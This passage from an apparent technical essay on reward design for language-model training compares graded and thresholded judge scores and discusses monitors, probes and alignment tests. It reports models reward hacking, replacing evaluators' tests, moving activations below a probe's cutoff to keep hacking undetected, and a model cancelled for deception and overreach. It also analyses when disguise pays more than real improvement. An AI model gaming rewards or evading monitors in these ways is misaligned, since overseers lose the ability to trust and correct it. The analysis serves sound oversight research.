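Adding a third level of quality can reverse the theoretical result. Suppose responses are equally likely to be bad, acceptable or excellent, and the threshold separates bad ones from the rest. The thresholded score gives acceptable and excellent responses the same reward, so it distinguishes only two of the three kinds of unequal pair. Its discriminative ability is 67% and its specificity is 100%, for an average of 83%. With the same evenly distributed bias as before, the raw score can reach an average of 87.5%, at a tolerance of 3/4. A second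 threshold would restore the advantage of coarse scores, and grouping can produce as many levels as it finds. But if quality varies continuously, almost no two responses are equally good, so giving two responses the same score ignores a real difference between them.

### If the bias is large

When bias exceeds half a level, a threshold can make the reward less accurate than the raw score. Suppose bad responses have a true quality of 0 and good ones 1, with a threshold at 0.5. A bad response with a bias of 0.6 passes and earns the same reward as a good response with no bias. The raw score would give the good response 0.4 more. If the biased style is easier to learn than the task, training on the thresholded reward does little to teach the model the task.

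The Wimbledon scores already violate the assumption. Skywork V1 gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won no title that year, and a slightly lower score to Farah, who was a champion. Any threshold that accepts all the champions therefore also accepts Sock.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases of known size in a judge's graded score by having a second judge add 0.5 whenever a response had a particular feature, such as praising itself. Reward hacking emerged in six of eight combinations of feature and task, after 68 to 478 training steps. On medical questions, the model scored 42.8 on the HealthBench benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

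Wang and colleagues did not test a threshold, but they did count a response as successful if its score without the bonus was above 0.5. With a threshold at 0.5, a bonus of 0.5 would lift any response with a score above zero past it, while a bonus of 0.3 would do this only for responses already above 0.2. The threshold would help most with small biases. These can matter too, because in their experiments hacking spread about as fast once it had begun with a bonus of 0.3 as with 0.5 or 1.

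A bias that is small at the start of training may also grow. Viswanathan and colleagues describe how bias varies among responses from a fixed starting distribution, but training moves the model away from that distribution. The fall in the gold score that Gao and colleagues measured seems to come largely from responses outside it, where nothing keeps the bias below half a level. A fixed threshold at least gives no extra reward for more bias once a response has passed it. Grouping lacks this protection because it ranks each new set of responses afresh, so a response with an even larger bias can form a new top group.

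### If nobody knows where to put the threshold

A misplaced threshold loses its advantage quickly. Return to two equally common levels with evenly distributed bias, and raise the threshold above the midpoint by a fraction x of the gap between levels. A share x of good responses now fails, and the average of discriminative ability and specificity falls to

1 − x + x²/2.

This drops below 5/6 once x exceeds about 0.18. At x = 0.25, the average is 78%, and more than a third of pairs of good responses get different rewards.

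Viswanathan and colleagues' own test includes a simple threshold at the median score for each question. It averaged only 62% to 64% across the four reward models and did worse than the raw score for every one. A median puts half the responses on each side, even if most of them are right.

Grouping doesn't require a single cutoff, but it still depends on the margin Δ. The researchers used 13 handwritten prompts to choose a margin for each reward model, then applied it to every training prompt. In their theory, however, the gap between levels can differ between prompts, so a margin that correctly ties the Wimbledon champions could also tie a right and a wrong answer to another question.

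A developer who uses a coarse monitor against misconduct faces the same difficulty, because the thresholds Wong and colleagues chose for their probe did not carry over to programming answers.

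## The case for keeping graded scores

Even a well-placed threshold discards information. The model can no longer learn from some differences between responses, and the overseer (the developer or whoever else watches the results) loses evidence of how the model's behavior is changing. A developer can avoid the second loss by recording the scores while training on flags.

### Groups with nothing to compare

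GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, and a yes/no reward can easily produce such groups. If all eight of a model's answers to a math problem are wrong, each earns 0, and the mean and standard deviation are also 0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that this leaves the advantage undefined, so standard implementations set it to zero. The same happens when all eight answers are right. *ExTra* (2026) proves that such a group then affects the model only through the KL penalty, if there is one.

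If each response passes independently with probability p, the chance that all G responses in a group get the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with identical rewards | Groups of 16 with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) puts the share of such groups at 85% at the worst point of the training it analyzes. Groups with mixed results also differ in how heavily GRPO weights their updates. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO scales a group's update by √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the number of responses in the group and k is the number that pass. In a group of 16, this factor is 0.24 if one response passes and 0.5 if eight do.

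Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run on a task the model could not do at all, where the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. Verma adds that useful prompts become scarcer as training succeeds, because the model starts to get every attempt at the easy prompts right while still getting every attempt at the hardest ones wrong. In another of Verma's runs, however, 70% of steps showed zero reward and the model still learned steadily from the rest.

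*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This doesn't prove that these problems held the model back, since a weaker model also fails more problems.

Graded rewards can provide a training signal in some groups where every answer gets the same flag. Suppose four wrong answers score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5. All four advantages are zero if the reward is the flag, but they are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63 if it is the score, so training on scores favors the answer closest to the threshold.

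*EP-GRPO* (2026) also lists remedies that keep the yes/no reward, such as drawing new samples until a group has mixed results, skipping prompts that are likely to be uninformative, and basing advantages on how uncertain the model was about each token. Skipping prompts saves computation, but none of these three remedies shows which wrong answer was closest to being right. Verma prefers a graded reward but warns that it gives the model more ways to raise its score without solving the task. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, two of the runs that degenerated used partial credit.

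### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Learning can also be slow when rewards are similar but not identical. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward raised to the power −1/3. For a given prompt, this variance is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two sampled responses. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold.

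Even an accurate reward model can have this problem, because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses. It could rank every pair correctly and still give all likely responses nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues showed that, for any starting model, some perfectly accurate reward model makes learning arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate reward model makes it fast. The inaccurate model succeeds by giving a single good response a much higher reward than everything else.

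They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model in place of human judgment. Five reward models trained on its labels correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers made a sixth reward by compressing the differences between the true scores, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the language model significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did.

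After one pass through the data, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy had a stronger correlation, at 0.94. In longer training, the imperfect reward models lost their advantage. The true reward leveled off sooner with these models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

These results don't always favor graded scores over flags. If half the responses pass, rewards of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.25, the highest possible on that scale, whereas scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of only 0.083. Flags have too little variance when the threshold is far from the scores the model's responses usually get. For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the flags have no variance, but the scores have a variance of 0.013.

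The training method matters as well. The main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so small reward differences within a group still produce large advantages.

Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters more than its size. They argue that variance helps when it separates better answers from worse ones, but does harm when the answers are equally good. Suppose four equally good answers have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.95. GRPO turns these into advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, about as large as those of the four wrong answers above, although there is nothing to learn. A flag would give all four an advantage of zero. An empty group is therefore a loss only if its responses differ in quality.

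One of Razin and colleagues' own results supports this reply. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, that gain did not lead to a higher true reward.

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) complicates the reply. Wei and colleagues deliberately created variance between equally good answers by adding random noise to yes/no rewards. On average, their models matched ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps and did 4% better after similar amounts of training. They suggest that the noise encourages exploration and steadies the updates. The noise can't reward near misses, because it doesn't depend on the response.

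The difference is probably that the noise is new each time, so the optimizer has no lasting preference to exploit, as with a simulated monitor's random errors. Variance in the scores of equally good answers is therefore most harmful when it follows a pattern, such as a consistent preference for longer answers.

### What training loses above the cutoff

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, measured the harm from discarding an entirely trustworthy score. They trained image models to draw a box around an object. The score was the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. Some models received this score as their reward, while for others the reward indicated only whether it exceeded 0.5 or 0.75.

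The researchers' algorithm, TailRL, treats a graded reward as a set of pass/fail tests, one at each possible cutoff. At each cutoff, it divides a fixed amount of credit among the responses that pass, so a response earns more for passing a cutoff that few others pass. Four responses with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 get credits of about 0.05, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.52. With a yes/no reward, TailRL becomes an existing method, MaxRL, which the researchers used for the binarized versions, with all other settings the same.

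| Overlap required in the evaluation | Trained on overlap above 0.5 | Trained on overlap above 0.75 | Trained on the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% of images | 78% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 24% | 39% |

Binarizing the reward did not hurt performance at the cutoff used in training, but the models did much worse at stricter cutoffs. Any box that passed earned the same reward, whether it was barely acceptable or nearly perfect. Sampling more boxes per image did not help, because each additional box was also scored only as pass or fail.

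But a graded reward is not enough by itself. GRPO did worse than TailRL on this task even when it received the full overlap and 64 times as many samples. In another experiment, the model had to speed up computer programs. Incorrect programs received a reward of zero and correct ones received their speedup, so copying the original earned 1. GRPO converged on copying, with more than 98% of its programs correct and an average reward just below 1. TailRL produced riskier programs and averaged 2.92.

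Both scores were direct measurements. With a learned judge, TailRL's emphasis on rare high scores could be dangerous, because those scores may be the judge's mistakes.

Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, found almost no benefit from using more reward levels. They trained models to click the right button or menu item in a screenshot, with a reward that depended on how far the click landed from the edge of the target. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 65.1% with 2 reward levels, 65.2% with 4, 65.2% with 6 and 64.8% with 8.

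The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The clicking benchmarks count any click inside the target as correct, so they measure only two levels of quality. The image models likewise all did equally well when the evaluation required an overlap of 0.5. The reward also had little room to matter, because reinforcement learning raised the final 3-billion-parameter model's average only from 66.4% to 68.4%.

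Feizi and colleagues also tried a continuous reward, which fell in proportion to the distance from the target. It gave only weak gradients, and the yes/no version was more stable. The size of the screen may explain this. If the greatest possible distance is 2,000 pixels, a click that misses by 20 pixels earns 0.99, and a hit earns 1. They used RLOO, which doesn't enlarge that difference. A continuous score can thus be nearly flat around the boundary between success and failure.

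### What the overseer loses

In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) considers what a developer can learn about a changing model from a judge's verdicts. The judge scores each response on several criteria, such as soundness and presentation, but reports only whether each score passes a cutoff. Cole calls a change a "stretch" if it moves every score away from the cutoff in proportion to its distance. No score crosses the cutoff during a stretch, so no verdict changes.

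For example, a criterion might be fully met above 0.6, partly met from 0.3 to 0.6 and not met below 0.3. A pass/fail report counts only fully met criteria as passes. During training, each soundness score moves to 1.5 times its original distance from 0.6, and each presentation score moves to half its original distance from 0.6. All scores follow a normal distribution.

| Criterion | Mean | Standard deviation | Not met | Partly met | Fully met |
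|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness before | 0.50 | 0.20 | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| Soundness after | 0.45 | 0.30 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Presentation before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2% | 29% | 69% |
| Presentation after | 0.65 | 0.10 | Almost 0% | 31% | 69% |

A response with a soundness score of 0.35, for instance, drops to 0.225. It failed before and still fails, but the failure is more serious. Every response stays on the same side of both cutoffs, so the pass rates and the share of responses that pass on both criteria don't change. An overseer who has the middle grade would notice that the share of responses with no adequate soundness had nearly doubled.

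The choice of score also affects the learner. If training rewards the three grades with 0, 0.5 and 1, the average reward for soundness falls from 0.57 to 0.50, which discourages the change. The average pass/fail reward stays at 0.31, so it doesn't discourage the change.

The algebra shows why one additional cutoff is enough in this case. For scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share above a cutoff τ depends only on

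(μ − τ)/σ.

A stretch around τ multiplies μ − τ and σ by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. A second cutoff τ′ gives another ratio, (μ − τ′)/σ. The two ratios differ by (τ′ − τ)/σ, so anyone who knows the cutoffs can work out σ, and then μ. Any stretch is therefore detectable if the scores are normally distributed and the cutoffs stay fixed. Cole proves this for any number of criteria, including correlated ones. Each criterion needs its own second cutoff, because a stretch can affect only one of them.

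Cole tested the idea with a language model judge that applied seven criteria to answers from MATH and from SciBench, a set of college-level science problems. Cole fitted the score distributions to 8,192 early responses from each benchmark, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. The pass/fail verdicts revealed none of the 14 stretches. With three grades and 1,024 responses, a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time on MATH and 97.7% on SciBench.

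These are best-case figures, because the test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which a developer would have to estimate. The stretches were also artificial. Cole searched four pools of responses from ordinary training for a harmful change that the verdicts would miss completely, and found none. The experiment shows that pass/fail verdicts can hide a deterioration, but not that training tends to produce one.

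### Changes that more grades do not reveal

Scores can change within a grade whether or not they are normally distributed. For example, a soundness score that falls from 0.25 to 0.05 counts as "not met" both times. More grades would expose some of these changes, but each new cutoff would also have to stay fixed. Cole found that the cutoffs drifted during training by more than sampling noise would explain. Rarely used grades are also hard to calibrate, and the middle grade accounted for about 17% of ratings overall but only 7% on one criterion.

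A more serious problem is that even continuous scores may not distinguish improvement in the model from a more flattering or confident style. Cole models ordinary improvement as a rise in one underlying quality, which raises the score on every criterion by an amount that depends on how strongly the criterion reflects that quality. A change in style could raise all the scores in the same proportions.

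Cole constructed two hypothetical models with the same distribution over all 2,187 combinations of grades on seven criteria, but their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Only outside evidence, such as correct answers or an independent judge, could distinguish them.

The model of ordinary improvement also works only on some tasks. On MATH and SciBench, it predicted changes in the grades much better than assuming no change. On HealthBench, it did worse than assuming no change, possibly because medical answers improve on some criteria and not others. An overseer can't treat departures from the model as suspicious on tasks where ordinary improvement also departs from it.

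### How many levels are there?

The arguments for coarse and graded scores rest on different assumptions about the task. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that every prompt has a limited number of quality levels, because people can perceive only differences above a certain size. A question that asks for the name of a Wimbledon champion has two levels, correct and incorrect, and a threshold removes the errors a judge makes by drawing finer distinctions. The overlap between two boxes has far more levels, which a program can measure exactly, so a threshold would remove useful information.

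On most tasks, a learned judge can distinguish some differences in quality but not all of them. Essays, for example, vary in quality by many degrees, but the judge may be able to distinguish only a few. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the judge's bias has a standard deviation of 0.1. If levels are 0.4 apart, the scale has room for three, and the judge ranks the better of two responses higher at least 99.8% of the time. If levels are 0.2 apart, the scale has room for six, but the judge ranks neighboring levels wrongly 8% of the time. If the bias were five times smaller, the judge could separate 13 levels as reliably as it now separates three.

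A developer can estimate this bias by collecting responses that people consider equally good and measuring how much the judge's scores for them differ. Grading the same response repeatedly would not be enough, because the judge may make the same mistake every time.

Cole's recommendation of at least three grades fits this approach when the middle grade describes something real, such as a partly correct solution. If every answer is either right or wrong, a middle grade mostly records the judge's uncertainty.

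Developers usually train a misconduct probe to separate two classes, such as honest and deceptive text, so a score of 0.6 instead of 0.9 may mean that the probe is less certain, not that the deception is milder. Some misconduct has no degrees of severity. For example, a program either replaces the evaluator's tests or leaves them alone. Penalizing this kind of hack in proportion to the probe's certainty rewards hacks that are harder to recognize, as the proportional penalties of Wong and colleagues did. Exaggeration does vary in severity, and a judge that can grade it lets training reward partial improvement.

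A score can help an overseer even when the score measures only certainty. Many of the lies that Cundy and Gleave's detector failed to flag scored well above truthful responses to the same prompts, which it also left unflagged.

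## Designs between a smooth score and a single threshold

A penalty can rise to its full size over a narrow range of scores or a wide one. One formula covers both cases:

penalty(s) = σ((s − τ)/T).

Here σ is the logistic function from the reward-model formula, τ is the score at which the penalty reaches half its full size, and T sets how gradually the penalty rises. As T shrinks toward zero, the curve approaches a step at τ.

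The curve is steepest at τ, where its slope is 1/(4T). If the score can take any value, the penalty rises by 1 in total, whatever T is. A larger T therefore spreads the same rise over a wider range of scores, which lowers the slope near τ and raises it farther away.

The table shows the effect on the sales assistant from the earlier example, which earns x for misbehavior of degree x. The penalty is twice the logistic function, with τ = 0.6.

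| T | Steepest slope of the logistic | Its slope at x = 0.9 | Best x | Where small steps from 0.9 lead | Penalty for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12.5 | 0.00002 | 0.51 | 1 | Practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

An optimizer at 0.9 improves only if the penalty changes faster there than the reward for misbehavior, so the logistic's slope at that point must exceed 0.5. Only the most gradual curve meets this condition, but it also penalizes honest responses the most.

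The slope at distance d from τ is steepest when T is about 0.65d. Even then, it is only about 0.22/d, so a designer who wants to correct behavior twice as far from τ has to accept half the slope.

### Where to put the slope

The penalty should slope across the scores that real misbehavior receives, so that partial improvement lowers it. It should be flat where the monitor can't distinguish between good responses, since a slope there only trains the model toward features that the monitor happens to score higher. Dropout-based grouping, from Viswanathan and colleagues, is one attempt to find these flat regions.

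The proportional penalty that Wong and colleagues used with their judge is steepest over the wrong range of scores. They rescaled the scores using two straight lines that meet at the cutoff, 3 out of 10. At the standard weight, each additional point on the judge's scale reduces the reward by 0.5 points below the cutoff but only 0.21 above it. In test data, more than 96% of the responses that were not hacks fell below the cutoff, so the penalty was most sensitive to score differences among responses that were nearly all legitimate.

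For their main monitor, Ustaomeroglu and Qu set the loss penalty to ln(1 + e^u) for tokens with a raw score u above zero, and to zero for all others. The penalty jumps from 0 to 0.69 at the cutoff, then rises with a slope between 0.5 and 1. Backpropagation uses only the slope, so the jump had no effect on training. Under this penalty, the model still moved its activations below the cutoff and kept hacking.

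Their reward design used steps, but many small steps can add up to a slope. In a response that passes the tests, an unflagged token earns 4 points and a flagged one loses 4. If the response has 1,000 tokens, each flagged token lowers its average reward by 0.008 points, so ten lower it by 0.08 and a hundred by 0.8. At 20 high-scoring tokens, the reward drops sharply because the response loses its reward for passing. Each token also has its own advantage, so training pushes hardest against the flagged passages. This design kept hacking near zero for 720 training steps.

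### Rewards that level off

With a reward model, the least trustworthy scores are often the highest. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of limiting them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. Their own method uses the reward

σ(r − r_ref),

where r is the reward model's score for a response and r_ref is its score for a response that the model wrote to the same prompt before this training. This is the logistic curve with τ = r_ref and T = 1, used as a reward instead of a penalty. It equals the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response is better than the old one.

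The curve limits the reward for extreme scores. Raising a response's lead over the reference from 5 points to 10 adds 5 to the raw reward but less than 0.007 to the transformed one. Suppose one way of writing always leads by 1 point, while another exploits a flaw to lead by 12 points one time in ten and ties otherwise. The exploit has the higher average raw reward, 1.2 to 1, but the consistent improvement has the higher average transformed reward, 0.73 to 0.55.

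Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 examples with PPO, a policy-gradient method in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict rewards. A language model then compared responses generated after this training with responses from the model before it. The model before PPO has a win rate of 50% by definition, and it scored 4.6 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark.

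| Reward | Win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.3 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Sigmoid of the lead | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The clipped reward probably failed because its ceiling rose with the average score. If the average rises from 2 to 10 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the ceiling rises from 3 to 11, so the model can keep increasing its reward by exploiting the reward model. When Fu and colleagues used fixed ceilings, lower ones reduced reward hacking.

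The position of the slope also mattered. Another curve, with τ three points above the reference and T = 1/3, was close to a threshold. Its slope at the starting point is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the standard curve. The model trained with this curve improved more slowly at first and later began to hack the reward.

The sigmoid is still rising where the reward model stops being reliable. The model's estimated probabilities tracked the judge's win rates up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points, and there the curve has 64% of its maximum slope. A fixed ceiling at that point would remove the remaining incentive to raise the score, but the developer would need outside judgments to know where to put it. Even so, training with the sigmoid kept the win rate high through a second pass over the data, while the win rate with min-max rescaling began to decline.

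The benefit was smaller with GRPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw rewards and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. On Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw rewards, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid helps mainly by keeping the critic stable, and GRPO has no critic.

GRPO's rescaling may also undo some of the leveling. Four responses with leads of 4, 5, 6 and 7 receive rewards between 0.982 and 0.999 under the sigmoid, but their advantages are −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91, so training still favors the most extreme score. The same applies to the nearly flat ends of a logistic penalty.

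### Random and secret thresholds

A monitor can also produce a slope by randomly varying a sharp threshold. Suppose it draws the threshold τ uniformly between 0.4 and 0.8 for each response. The probability that it flags a response with score s is then the cumulative distribution of τ at s, which is 0 up to 0.4, (s − 0.4)/0.4 between 0.4 and 0.8, and 1 from 0.8. Drawing τ from a logistic distribution would produce the logistic penalty in the same way.

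With a penalty of 2, each additional 0.1 of misbehavior between 0.4 and 0.8 adds 0.1 to the sales assistant's reward and 0.5 to its expected penalty, so its best choice is 0.4, where the monitor never flags it. A uniformly random threshold has a definite lower limit that an optimizer can learn, whereas under the earlier Gaussian noise any level of misbehavior might be flagged.

If the company instead draws the threshold once and keeps it secret, an optimizer with a single attempt should still choose 0.4, but one with several attempts can use bisection to find the threshold, since it stays fixed between attempts.

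| Situation | Threshold redrawn each time | One secret threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Best x for a single attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best x after ten well-chosen attempts | 0.4 | Just under the line, which is at 0.6 on average |
| Repeating a request that scores 0.7 | Passes one time in four | Always passes or never does |

Redrawing the threshold suits training, where the average reward matters. It is a poor defense against an outside attacker who needs to succeed only once, because a request that scores 0.7 will get through after about four attempts. With one fixed secret threshold, the same request has a 75% chance of never getting through, however often the attacker repeats it.

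In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) studied random thresholds for people who can pay to look better qualified, for instance through extra preparation for an admissions test. They rejected secrecy as impractical because some information leaks over time. In their design, the decision-maker publishes the probability of acceptance at each score. Nobody has a reason to move to a higher score if doing so costs more than the gain in probability is worth.

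In one of their examples, half the applicants are qualified, and an unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one by giving up half the value of acceptance. Any fixed rule is right 50% of the time, because it ends up accepting or rejecting everyone. Accepting apparently unqualified applicants half the time removes the reason to imitate, and accuracy rises to 75%.

For an AI monitor, the slope has to discourage misbehavior without making disguise worthwhile. Suppose that for each unit it lowers the score, the model loses g in reward if it behaves better and k if it disguises its behavior. A slope between g and k makes better behavior worthwhile but not disguise. Such a slope exists only if k is greater than g. If k is smaller, any slope steep enough to affect the model will favor disguise. This is probably the case when a probe is part of the training loss, because the model's activations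 can move without any loss of task reward.

A wider range of thresholds gives a gentler slope. In the sales example, thresholds between 0.4 and 0.8 with a penalty of 2 give a slope of 5, so disguise is worthwhile unless it reduces reward by more than 5 per unit. Thresholds spread from 0 to 1 give a slope of 2, which is still greater than g, which is 1, so honesty remains the best choice. On average, this widest version is a proportional penalty.

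Random thresholds are also hard to maintain. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the decision-maker can do even better by abandoning it after people have responded. Once nobody is manipulating their score, a sharp cutoff makes fewer mistakes, but using it brings the manipulation back. Braverman and Garg suggest making the scores noisier, because a decision-maker can commit more easily to having less information than to ignoring information it already has.

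### Scores for the overseer, flags for the optimizer

A developer who trains only on flags can still store every score for people to read. If the threshold were 0.5, for example, they could see the average score of unflagged responses rise from 0.1 to 0.45. They couldn't tell from the scores whether behavior had worsened or the monitor had become less reliable, so someone would still have to read the responses.

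A probe's effect on accuracy can depend on how its output is used. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project from a Stanford course, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used one probe for correct answers in several ways on arithmetic puzzles, with a model of half a billion parameters. Choosing among 16 finished answers with the probe, without further training, raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Training the model with the probe's output as the only reward raised that output to 0.99 but lowered accuracy from 55% to 24%. The model had learned to write phrases such as "step by step" that had accompanied correct answers.

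Two limited uses of the probe in training did not reduce accuracy. In one, the students multiplied the probe's output by the reward from an exact answer checker, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. In the other, they used the probe to choose four of every eight responses for training, and the checker supplied the reward. Accuracy was 61% and 60%, respectively, compared with 58% for ordinary training, but neither gain was clearly distinguishable from chance. Both versions kept the answer checker, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of limiting the probe from that of an exact reward.

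Stored scores can still reach the optimizer through the people who read them. A researcher who changes a run ten times, each time choosing among four settings, passes on at most 20 bits, while the 102,400 flags in one of Wong and colleagues' runs could carry up to 102,400. But the researcher's bits can matter more, because the researcher understands what the scores mean and each change affects the whole run.

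Such adjustments are easy to make without intending to train on the monitor's scores. Ustaomeroglu and Qu prepared their monitor without using the later model that hacks, but they acknowledge that inspecting that model's outputs influenced the threshold for flagging a whole response. They also used eight of the model's hacks to set the weights of the loss penalties.

Some changes a developer makes in response to the scores help the model evade the monitor more than others. If rising scores lead the developer to find and close a loophole in the test program, the model loses a way to cheat and doesn't learn how to lower its score. If the developer restarts training with whichever settings produced the lowest scores, this selects for hiding bad behavior as much as for behaving well. A program that tunes settings this way over thousands of runs makes the stored score a training target again.

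The developer can limit the leak by deciding in advance how to respond to the scores. For example, they could stop a run for inspection if more than 5% of unflagged responses score above 0.3. Each check then passes on at most one bit of information about the scores, as long as the developer doesn't use the inspection to select for lower scores.

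## Monitors kept out of training and used as pass/fail tests

A developer can also leave a monitor out of training and apply it only to the finished model. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the company canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on these tests. The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do.

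After such a failure, a developer can discard the model and train another one differently, or train the failed model further until it passes.

### Discarding failed models or correcting them

Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that these two responses lead to very different results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning) summarizes the argument. Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The test is also easy to circumvent, because a small change to the weights is enough to make a failing misaligned model pass.

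The table shows what happens to 1,000 models, of which 100 are aligned.

| Response to a failed test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the model | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Train it until it passes | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Discarding models that fail the test leaves ordinary models that happen to pass, so Bayes' rule applies and passing raises the probability of alignment from 10% to 50%. Correcting the models that fail removes the evidence that they were misaligned. Similarly, asking random passers-by to translate a sentence into French is a good way to find a French speaker, but advertising a large prize for the translation is not, because anyone can look up the answer.

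The 50% figure follows from the assumptions by arithmetic. The 10% figure also assumes that training finds the most direct way to pass the test and leaves the misalignment in place, which is plausible but not certain when the test is easy to circumvent.

One objection is that aligned models may be rarer than this and tests less accurate. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Three such tests with independent errors would raise this to only about 7%, so validation can't make up for a lack of good training ideas.

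### When training on the test might be better

Critics of MacDermott's argument deny that there is a clear line between measures for training and measures for validation. Ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with alignment, such as answers that people judge honest. Training on one more measure may make that measure less useful as a test, but it may also produce more aligned models.

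Both effects appear in Bayes' rule, written with odds:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is 9 in MacDermott's example. The other cases in the table are hypothetical.

| Use of the test | Aligned models before testing | Likelihood ratio | Aligned models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
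| Kept out of training | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| In training, teaches only evasion | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| In training, improves some models | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| In training, improves most models | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| In training, favors misaligned models | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |

In the fourth case, the test no longer distinguishes between models, but the developer still does better by training on it than by holding it back. This could happen if the developer trains on the test early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass, and the good behavior persists as the model becomes more capable. The last case could arise with a test that counts how many mistakes a model admits. An honest model with minor flaws would admit some, while a dishonest one could deny making any.

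Discarding models is also expensive. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so a developer needs between five and six complete training runs on average to get a passing model. A company that can afford only three runs has a 55% chance of getting none.

The example also treats each training idea as an independent draw, but ideas from the same field probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no idea works and a 50% chance that 20% of them do. The average is still 10%, and if the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if nine models fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only about a 21% chance of being aligned, because nine failures make it more likely that no idea works. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes ends up with an aligned one about 35% of the time.

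The critics recommend running the test on cheap trial models to learn which training ideas to abandon. This is a sensible use of a good test, but each decision based on a result fits the next model a little more closely to the test.

### Counting the possible histories

Suppose the test has N cases, drawn at random from the situations the developer cares about. The share of cases in which the monitor flags a model will differ somewhat from the share it would flag over all such situations. For a model chosen before anyone has seen a result, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error larger than ε to

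2e^(−2Nε²).

This guarantee fails if earlier results influenced the choice of model, because the developer may have chosen it for its luck on these particular cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, recover a guarantee by counting. After n pass/fail results, there are at most 2^n possible histories. If each history leads the developer to one particular next model, there are at most 2^n candidates for that model, and all of them were fixed before the test began. Adding up their probabilities of a large error, which statisticians call a union bound, gives at most 2^n × 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

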